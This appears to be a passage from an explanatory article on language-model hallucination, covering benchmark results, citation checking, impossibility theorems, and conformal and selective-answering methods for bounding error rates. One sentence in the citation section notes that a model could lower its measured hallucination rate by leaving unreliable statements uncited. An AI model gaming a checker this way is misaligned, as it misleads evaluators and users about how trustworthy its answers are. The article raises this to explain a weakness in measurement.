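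More reasoning didn't reliably replace search. On legal cases without search, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 25.7% at high effort, but Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% at every setting. DeepSeek's reasoning and non-reasoning models had nearly the same average. Fan and colleagues point out that models that reason more also write longer answers with more claims, so they have more chances to be wrong.

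In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, models often declined questions about artworks and papers that the researchers had invented, but tended to give wrong answers about real ones that few people had heard of. This suggests that models most need a source when a subject is real but obscure. Fan and colleagues suspect that the training data contains enough about an obscure paper to encourage a guess but too little to get the details right. If they are right, a model that searched only when a subject seemed wholly unfamiliar would often fail to search when it was about to make a mistake.

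### How a mistake enters the prompt

In a conversation, the software sends the earlier questions and replies back to the model with each new question. The second answer therefore comes from

p(answer₂ | question₁, answer₁, question₂),

and the first answer affects the probabilities just as the hostel's notice does. Suppose the model has invented a dinner time of 19:00, and the guest asks whether there is time to eat before the last bus. The prompt now contains a bus at 18:10 and dinner at 19:00. A model that reads both correctly will answer no. Its reasoning is sound and its answer agrees with the prompt, but half of the evidence is its own invention.

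Hallucination rates in HalluHard rose over the three turns in the fields with citations. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own mistakes. They counted how many wrong references from the first turn reappeared in later turns. On research questions, GPT-5.2 repeated 34 of 166 (20%) without reasoning and 12.5% with reasoning, while Opus 4.5 repeated 4%.

Those counts only partly support the explanation. A model whose weights strongly associate a subject with a wrong reference may give that reference twice without copying its earlier answer. This could have happened here, because Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate was almost the same at temperature 0 (60.0%) as at temperature 1 (59.6%), which suggests that most of its errors were systematic. Follow-up questions may also ask for finer detail than the opening question. To isolate the effect of the transcript, researchers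 could ask the same follow-up after replacing the wrong reference with the right one.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are more confident in answers presented as their own, which also fits the explanation. But a long conversation isn't always harmful. In programming conversations, hallucinations became less common in later turns. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the conversations narrowing from "build X" to fixing one function.

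A user who spots an error can correct it in the next message, but the false statement stays in the prompt alongside the correction. The user can remove the false statement by starting a new conversation with the source text.

### What a citation lets a reader check

A citation lets a reader who doubts a claim check whether a particular page supports it, which is easier than finding out whether the claim is true. A program can attempt the same check. The citation also shows what kind of source the answer relies on, so a doctor can treat a national guideline differently from a forum post.

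Whether a cited source exists is the easiest thing to check about a citation and the least informative. HalluHard gives the example of a claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The citation correctly names Wei and colleagues' paper, but SimpleQA requires answers that don't change over time. A reader who searched for the paper's title would find it and might not check further.

Such cases are common. For research questions, Fan and colleagues report separate failure rates for references and content. Combining these with the overall rates divides each model's claims into three groups.

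| Model | Wrong reference | Right reference, unsupported claim | Right reference, supported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no search | 28% | 47% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2, search | 6% | 46% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 39% | 45% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 7% | 23% | 70% |

Search nearly eliminated wrong references. But about half of the correct references that GPT-5.2 gave with search, and about a quarter of Opus 4.5's, didn't support the claim attached to them. Fan and colleagues note that the models can't open PDFs from the links they retrieve, so they may cite a research paper after seeing little more than a summary. Opus was probably more reliable partly because it cited more encyclopedias, which it could read, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers.

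Two postgraduate students needed about ten hours to annotate some 120 claims, or around five minutes per claim, because they had to understand the papers first. They agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content judgements. HalluHard's automatic judge matched their judgements on 87.9%, compared with 81.8% for SAFE, an older checker that reads only search-result snippets, which often omit the table or footnote needed to settle a claim.

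An application could use such a judge to block unsupported replies, but a judge with the error rates of the FACTS judges would still let many through. Suppose 30 of 100 replies contain an unsupported claim. Gemini 2.5 Flash would pass about 15 of those and 58 of the 70 good ones, so 21% of the replies that reached users would still contain an unsupported claim. GPT-5 would lower this to 16%, but it would also block 19 good replies. Newer judges may be more accurate, though a developer would have to check this against human ratings.

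HalluHard's system extracts only cited claims for checking, so a model could lower its measured hallucination rate by leaving its least reliable statements uncited. An application can prevent this by refusing to display uncited sentences, but that makes answers stiffer.

When the source is in the prompt, software can require a word-for-word quotation for every claim and search the source for that exact string. This check needs no judgement and confirms that the quotation is in the source, but it doesn't test whether the quotation supports the claim. For example, if a hostel's notice includes "Breakfast is at 7:30", that quotation would pass the check for the claim "Breakfast is at 7:30 and costs €12", even though it doesn't mention a price.

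## What can be proved about errors

A guarantee about errors needs a proof because it has to cover questions that nobody has asked yet. Several theorems show that no model can answer every possible question correctly. These theorems don't set a minimum error rate on ordinary questions, though the bound based on facts that appear once in the training text does. A developer can prove a maximum error rate for a particular system by testing it, as long as later questions resemble the test.

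### A truth that contradicts every model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, proved that for any list of models a computer could generate, there is a set of right answers on which every model on the list makes mistakes. They used diagonalisation, a technique Georg Cantor developed to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Suppose three models answer three yes-or-no questions as follows.

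| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | no | **no** |
| Truth | no | no | yes |

The last row reverses the answers in bold, so each model is wrong at least once. The same construction works for infinite lists of models and questions. To show that every model makes infinitely many errors, Xu and colleagues allow any text as an answer and define the right answer to question n as a text that none of the first n models gives. Model 5 is then wrong on question 5 and every later question. The list can include a model at every stage of its training, so more training doesn't prevent these errors.

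The proof assumes that each question has exactly one right answer, that a model is a computer program that always finishes, and that it learns only from examples of questions with their right answers. It then sets the right answers to contradict the model's output. Real models are computer programs, but real facts, such as the capital of France, don't depend on what models output. A program can also store any finite list of facts in a table and look them up without a mistake. The theorem therefore puts no lower limit on the error rate for ordinary questions.

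Xu and colleagues' result has more bearing on heavy computation. One of their examples is listing every string of a given length that uses only two letters. There are 1,048,576 such strings of 20 letters, and each extra letter doubles the number. Any model that has to answer must fail at some length if its running time grows more slowly than the number of strings.

Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also write that their theorem for individual models doesn't apply when a model can use a database or search engine, because the model then gets information about the truth from outside its training examples. Their broader conclusion, that hallucination "cannot be eliminated in the real world", is therefore too strong for systems that can look things up or decline to answer.

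### Declining without missing provable answers

In *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, Imamura (2026) asks how much a system can answer if it must never be wrong. The system must eventually reply to every question with "yes", "no" or "abstain".

For example, some statements in formal arithmetic have a proof, some have a refutation, and some have neither. An ideal system would answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one, and could abstain on the rest. Imamura uses a classical result, computable inseparability, to show that no computer program can do this. A program that searches through all possible proofs will eventually find a proof or a refutation if either exists. If neither exists, the search never ends, and there is no general rule for when the program can safely give up. A program that stops after a billion steps makes no errors,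 but it abstains on some statements that have longer proofs.

The result applies only when perfect correctness is required and the questions include two groups that no program can fully separate. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication doesn't meet the second condition, because a known procedure settles every statement in it. Neither does a finite list of birthdays. Imamura states that the theorem does not estimate real hallucination rates. It also doesn't show how many ordinary questions a cautious system must decline.

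### Confidence inside the network

Karpowicz studied how a model combines the contributions of its internal parts, such as attention heads, instead of what it can learn. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, treats the parts as bidders in an auction and lists four desirable properties:

- Each part does best by reporting its knowledge truthfully.
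- The contributions of all the parts balance, so that combining them creates no extra confidence.
- Every part with relevant knowledge has a reason to take part.
- The answer is the best one that the available knowledge allows.

The four can't all hold when every part has the same relevant fact and competes to assert it. The proof also assumes that the parts' knowledge varies independently, that honesty is each part's best choice whatever the others report, and that no single available answer expresses the whole relevant truth. Karpowicz notes that the conflict can disappear if honesty has to be the best choice only on average.

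A second version of the theorem is closer to how language models work, because the parts output probabilities. Suppose two parts give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the token that appears next, and the network averages them to 0.7. The pretraining penalty, −ln p, averages 0.40 across the two parts (0.11 and 0.69) but is 0.36 for the combined probability. Karpowicz treats the difference of 0.04 as confidence that did not come from the parts.

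The difference is the same whether the token is true or false, and Karpowicz says the theorem doesn't prove that the output must be incorrect. A third version covers transformers, the type of network behind current language models. In that version, the size of the excess depends on how the analyst divides the network into parts, even though the model's answers stay the same, so the excess can't be an error rate.

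Karpowicz also proves that, under certain conditions, a program can check whether supplied evidence supports an answer. An answer that passes this check can still be false, as with the outdated bus timetable in the previous section.

### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on without end. A model that is right on the first 20 questions and wrong on all the others makes infinitely many errors, but people ask one of those other questions only about one time in a million (2⁻²⁰).

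Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, use this distinction to answer Xu and colleagues. They first prove a stronger version of the diagonal result: there is a single set of right answers for which every possible model gets infinitely many questions wrong. They then prove that, even for that set, enough good training data can make the probability of an error on a randomly drawn question as small as desired. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that if models make frequent mistakes in practice, the cause must be the data or the algorithm, not the limit established by the diagonal argument.

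Suzuki and colleagues' proof uses a simple program that memorises the training answers to short questions and returns an empty reply to everything else. The proof assumes that the training questions come from the same distribution as later questions, and that every training answer is acceptable. The training data must include nearly every short question. With an alphabet of 27 characters and questions of up to 20 characters, their formula requires more than 10³⁰ examples. They acknowledge that the amount can be huge, and show that it can't be much smaller without further assumptions about language.

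Suzuki and colleagues have therefore shown that the diagonal argument doesn't force a high error rate, but they haven't shown that any realistic amount of training produces a low one. Their result is compatible with the bound based on facts that appear only once, because that bound applies when the training text omits many facts. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) accepts that a model can avoid the diagonal errors by saying "I don't know", but argues that a model that generalises beyond its data isn't guaranteed to be correct.

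### Avoiding falsehood and covering every truth

A model can avoid falsehoods by repeating a few safe statements, but it then leaves out most of what is true. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) examines this conflict between consistency (producing only valid text) and breadth (being able to produce all valid text). Failure of breadth is called mode collapse.

Suppose a model learns a hotel's room numbers only from examples of real rooms, and it has seen every number from 1 to 40. These examples don't show whether room 41 exists, so the model may be inventing a room if it mentions 41 and leaving out a real one if it never does. An example of a guest staying in room 41 would show that the room exists, but would leave the same uncertainty about room 42.

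In the formal version, a model is given a growing sample of valid strings from an unknown infinite set and has to produce valid strings that aren't in the sample. For many collections of possible sets, no model in a broad class that includes next-token predictors can achieve both consistency and breadth, even as the sample grows without limit. Karpowicz cites a related proof by Karbasi and colleagues that a program can't learn to detect hallucinations from correct examples alone, but can if experts also supply labelled errors.

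*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that for every rate of hallucination there is a collection of languages that a program can generate at that rate but no lower. A similar result holds for combinations of error rate and breadth. These collections were constructed for the proof, so the results don't show which rate applies to biographies or medical questions. They do support reporting a system's error rate together with how much it leaves out.

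### Testing a threshold

A system can be useful without answering every question correctly. In *selective answering*, software gives each answer a confidence score, such as how closely several sampled answers agree, and releases only answers that score above a threshold. The developer can choose the threshold using one set of questions, then measure errors at that threshold on a separate set.

Suppose the developer draws 1,000 new questions at random from those the application receives. The software releases 600 answers and 18 of them are wrong, an observed error rate of 3%. The true rate could be higher, because the sample may have been lucky. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which 18 or fewer errors would occur only 5% of the time:

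Σₖ₌₀¹⁸ C(600, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁶⁰⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.05

The solution is about 4.4%. If many developers followed this procedure, no more than about 5% of them would get a bound below their system's true error rate. The bound applies to the error rate among released answers, so a particular answer can still be false.

Showing that an error rate is low requires a much larger test. If a test of n answers finds no errors, the 95% upper confidence bound p on the error rate satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n is roughly 3/p. If the test finds one error, reaching the same bound takes over 50% more answers.

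| Error rate to rule out | Answers needed with no errors | Answers needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

A developer who wants to support a claim that the error rate is below 0.1% therefore needs about 3,000 released answers with no errors. If the software declines 40% of questions, the developer has to ask about 5,000. Grading the answers at five minutes each, the time it took to check a research claim in the HalluHard study, would take 250 hours. Asking 300 questions ten times each would not be enough, because repeated answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together.

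The developer must also fix the threshold before seeing the test results. If someone tries 20 thresholds on the same test and keeps the most favourable one, the chance that its bound is too low can be far above 5%. One solution is to divide the 5% by 20 and calculate each bound at 99.75% confidence. Ruling out an error rate of 0.1% then takes about 5,990 answers without an error, twice as many as before. Choosing the threshold on one set of questions and testing it on another usually requires fewer answers.

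Recent methods automatically choose the confidence threshold for releasing answers. *COIN* (2025) uses the errors in a graded sample to calculate a high-probability bound on the failure rate among released answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) calculates such a bound for different thresholds and keeps the one that releases the most answers while meeting the target failure rate. Both methods work with any confidence score. A poor score doesn't invalidate the bound, but it causes the methods to withhold more correct answers.

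### Conformal methods

Conformal methods also set a threshold from graded questions. Their proofs rely on *exchangeability*, the assumption that the new question could equally well have appeared anywhere among the graded ones. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) tested the approach on Gemini Pro, a Google model from 2023. The model gave one answer at temperature zero and ten more at 0.9, then judged how many of the ten matched the first. The software withheld the first answer if the count fell below the threshold.

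With n graded questions and a permitted error rate of α, the method picks the lowest threshold for which

(wrong answers released + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 100 questions and a limit of 10%, the threshold may let through at most nine wrong answers. The added 1 allows for the possibility that the model gets the next question wrong. It also sets a minimum sample size. In the experiment, with a limit of 5% and only 10 or 15 graded questions, 1/(n + 1) alone exceeded the limit, so the software declined every question. A limit of 0.1% requires at least 999 questions.

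That is fewer than the 2,995 answers in the table because the basic conformal guarantee is weaker. It holds on average over all the sets of questions a developer might have drawn, so a particular set can still produce a threshold that is too permissive. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also test versions whose guarantee holds with a stated probability, such as 95%, over the choice of questions.

The limit counts errors as a share of all questions, including those the model declines. If the model declines 80 of 100 questions and gets five of the other 20 wrong, it meets a 5% limit, even though a quarter of the answers users see are wrong.

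Controlling the share of wrong answers among those released is harder. A stricter threshold never lets through more wrong answers, but it may remove a larger proportion of the right answers than of the wrong ones, so the share that are wrong can rise. The standard conformal proof requires a measure that can't rise as the threshold becomes stricter. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) therefore offers asymptotic control, in which the proved limit may not hold exactly for a small sample of graded questions but is approached as the sample grows.

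Some conformal methods return several answers instead of declining to answer. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) aims to produce a set that contains at least one right answer with a chosen probability. A list of four possible diagnoses could help a doctor who will run further tests, but the guarantee doesn't indicate which answer to use when someone needs a single dose.

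### Removing claims from a long answer

In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) remove only the doubtful claims from longer answers. GPT-4 splits its answer into claims, software scores each claim by how often it appears in five other sampled answers, and GPT-4 merges the claims that pass a threshold.

To set the threshold, people grade the claims in a sample of answers. For each answer, the software finds the lowest threshold that removes every false claim, then sorts these thresholds from lowest to highest. With 50 graded answers and a target of 80%, it applies the 41st to new answers. A new answer's own threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 positions around the 50 existing ones, so the probability that it is no higher than the 41st is 41/51, or just over 80%. In that case the shortened answer contains no false claims.

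Mohri and Hashimoto graded 50 GPT-4 answers from each of three sets of questions. On biographies, removing around half of the claims raised the share of answers with no false claims from roughly a quarter to about 80%. On questions from Google searches, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share by about 15 percentage points. On mathematics problems, removing about 10% of the steps gave a similar gain. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the method deleted his date of birth and a statement about award nominations, but kept his profession and his newspaper.

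The 80% is an average over all subjects. If three-quarters of users ask about famous people and 95% of those biographies are error-free, the system meets the target even if only 35% of biographies of obscure people are error-free. An empty answer also counts as correct, so the guarantee doesn't ensure that anything useful remains. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their answers into halves, using one to set the threshold and the other to test it, the share of correct answers varied with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.

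### What a strict limit costs

A stricter error limit can remove far more right answers than wrong ones. The table gives results from Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' largest samples, using a score based on the expected number of matching answers. The last column gives the share of released answers that were wrong.

| Questions | Permitted error rate | Wrong, of all questions | Declined | Wrong, of answers released |
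|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences | 10% | 8.2% | 11.7% | 9% |
| Temporal Sequences | 5% | 3.5% | 33.1% | 5% |
| TriviaQA | 20% | 14.2% | 11.5% | 16% |
| TriviaQA | 10% | 7.1% | 65.3% | 20% |

On Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about people's schedules, the stricter limit nearly tripled the share of questions declined and made the answers the system still gave more reliable. On TriviaQA, the system also met the stricter limit, but its remaining answers became less reliable, because wrong answers fell from 14 to 7 per 100 questions while right answers fell from 74 to 28.

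The weak point was the score, which didn't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough. When the researchers used a simple count of matching answers instead, tightening the TriviaQA limit from 20% to 10% raised the share of questions declined from 14% to 100%. Presumably too many wrong answers had the highest possible count, so the only way to meet the limit was to decline everything. No threshold on agreement can remove such confidently repeated errors. A better score can allow more answers at the same limit. On Temporal Sequences at 5%, the software declined 33% of questions when it used the expected number of matches as the score, and 61% when it used the probability the model gave to its answer.

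### When the proof stops applying

All these bounds assume that later questions resemble the test questions, that the grader is right, and that the system hasn't changed. The system includes the model, the prompt, the sampling settings, any search tool and the confidence score. If any of these assumptions fails, the calculation still describes the old test but no longer bounds errors in use.

Even a few unfamiliar questions can raise the bound considerably. Suppose the proved bound is 4.4%, and 5% of the answers released later are to a kind of question missing from the test. If all of those answers could be wrong, the bound rises to 0.95 × 4.4% + 5%, or about 9.2%. A developer can reduce this risk by testing important groups of questions separately, but each group then needs its own sample.

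Grading errors also weaken the bound. If the grader in the earlier example had marked 12 wrong answers as right, the true count would be 30 errors in 600 answers, and the upper bound would be about 6.7% instead of 4.4%. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked their automatic graders by hand on 100 answers to the Temporal Sequences puzzles. A grader that compared words made 13 or 45 mistakes, depending on the formula. They chose a language model as the grader and estimated that the error rate measured this way could be up to five percentage points too low, which is as large as the stricter limit.

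A new prompt can change both the answers and their scores. Suppose the developer of the 600-answer system adds an instruction to be concise, which makes the sampled answers agree more often. If 50 answers that the software used to withhold now pass the threshold, and 20 of them are wrong, the system makes 38 errors in 650 answers, or 5.8%. This is above the proved limit of 4.4%, although the model's weights and the threshold have not changed.

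Further fine-tuning can do more damage because it may erase facts. It may also make agreement between samples a much weaker sign of truth, as Huang and colleagues found with instruction tuning. A threshold set before such training could therefore let through many more errors afterwards. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tested a larger change by setting the threshold with claims from GPT-4 and applying it to answers from Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. The share of correct answers could fall below the target, especially when the target was high. Some scoring methods held up better but removed many more claims.

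The bound may not hold for prompts longer than those tested, even if the system hasn't changed, because accuracy often falls as the prompt grows. For example, a developer might measure errors only on short prompts, and users might then paste in whole contracts. The developer could apply the bound only to prompts up to the tested length, or draw a new sample that includes long ones.

After any of these changes, the developer has to measure the error rate again. The old questions can be reused if nobody used them to design the new version. If a team tries ten prompts on the same 600 questions and keeps the best, it has used those questions to choose the prompt, so it needs fresh ones for the final measurement. A team that changes its prompt every week might find grading each version too expensive, and could instead test its changes together once a month.
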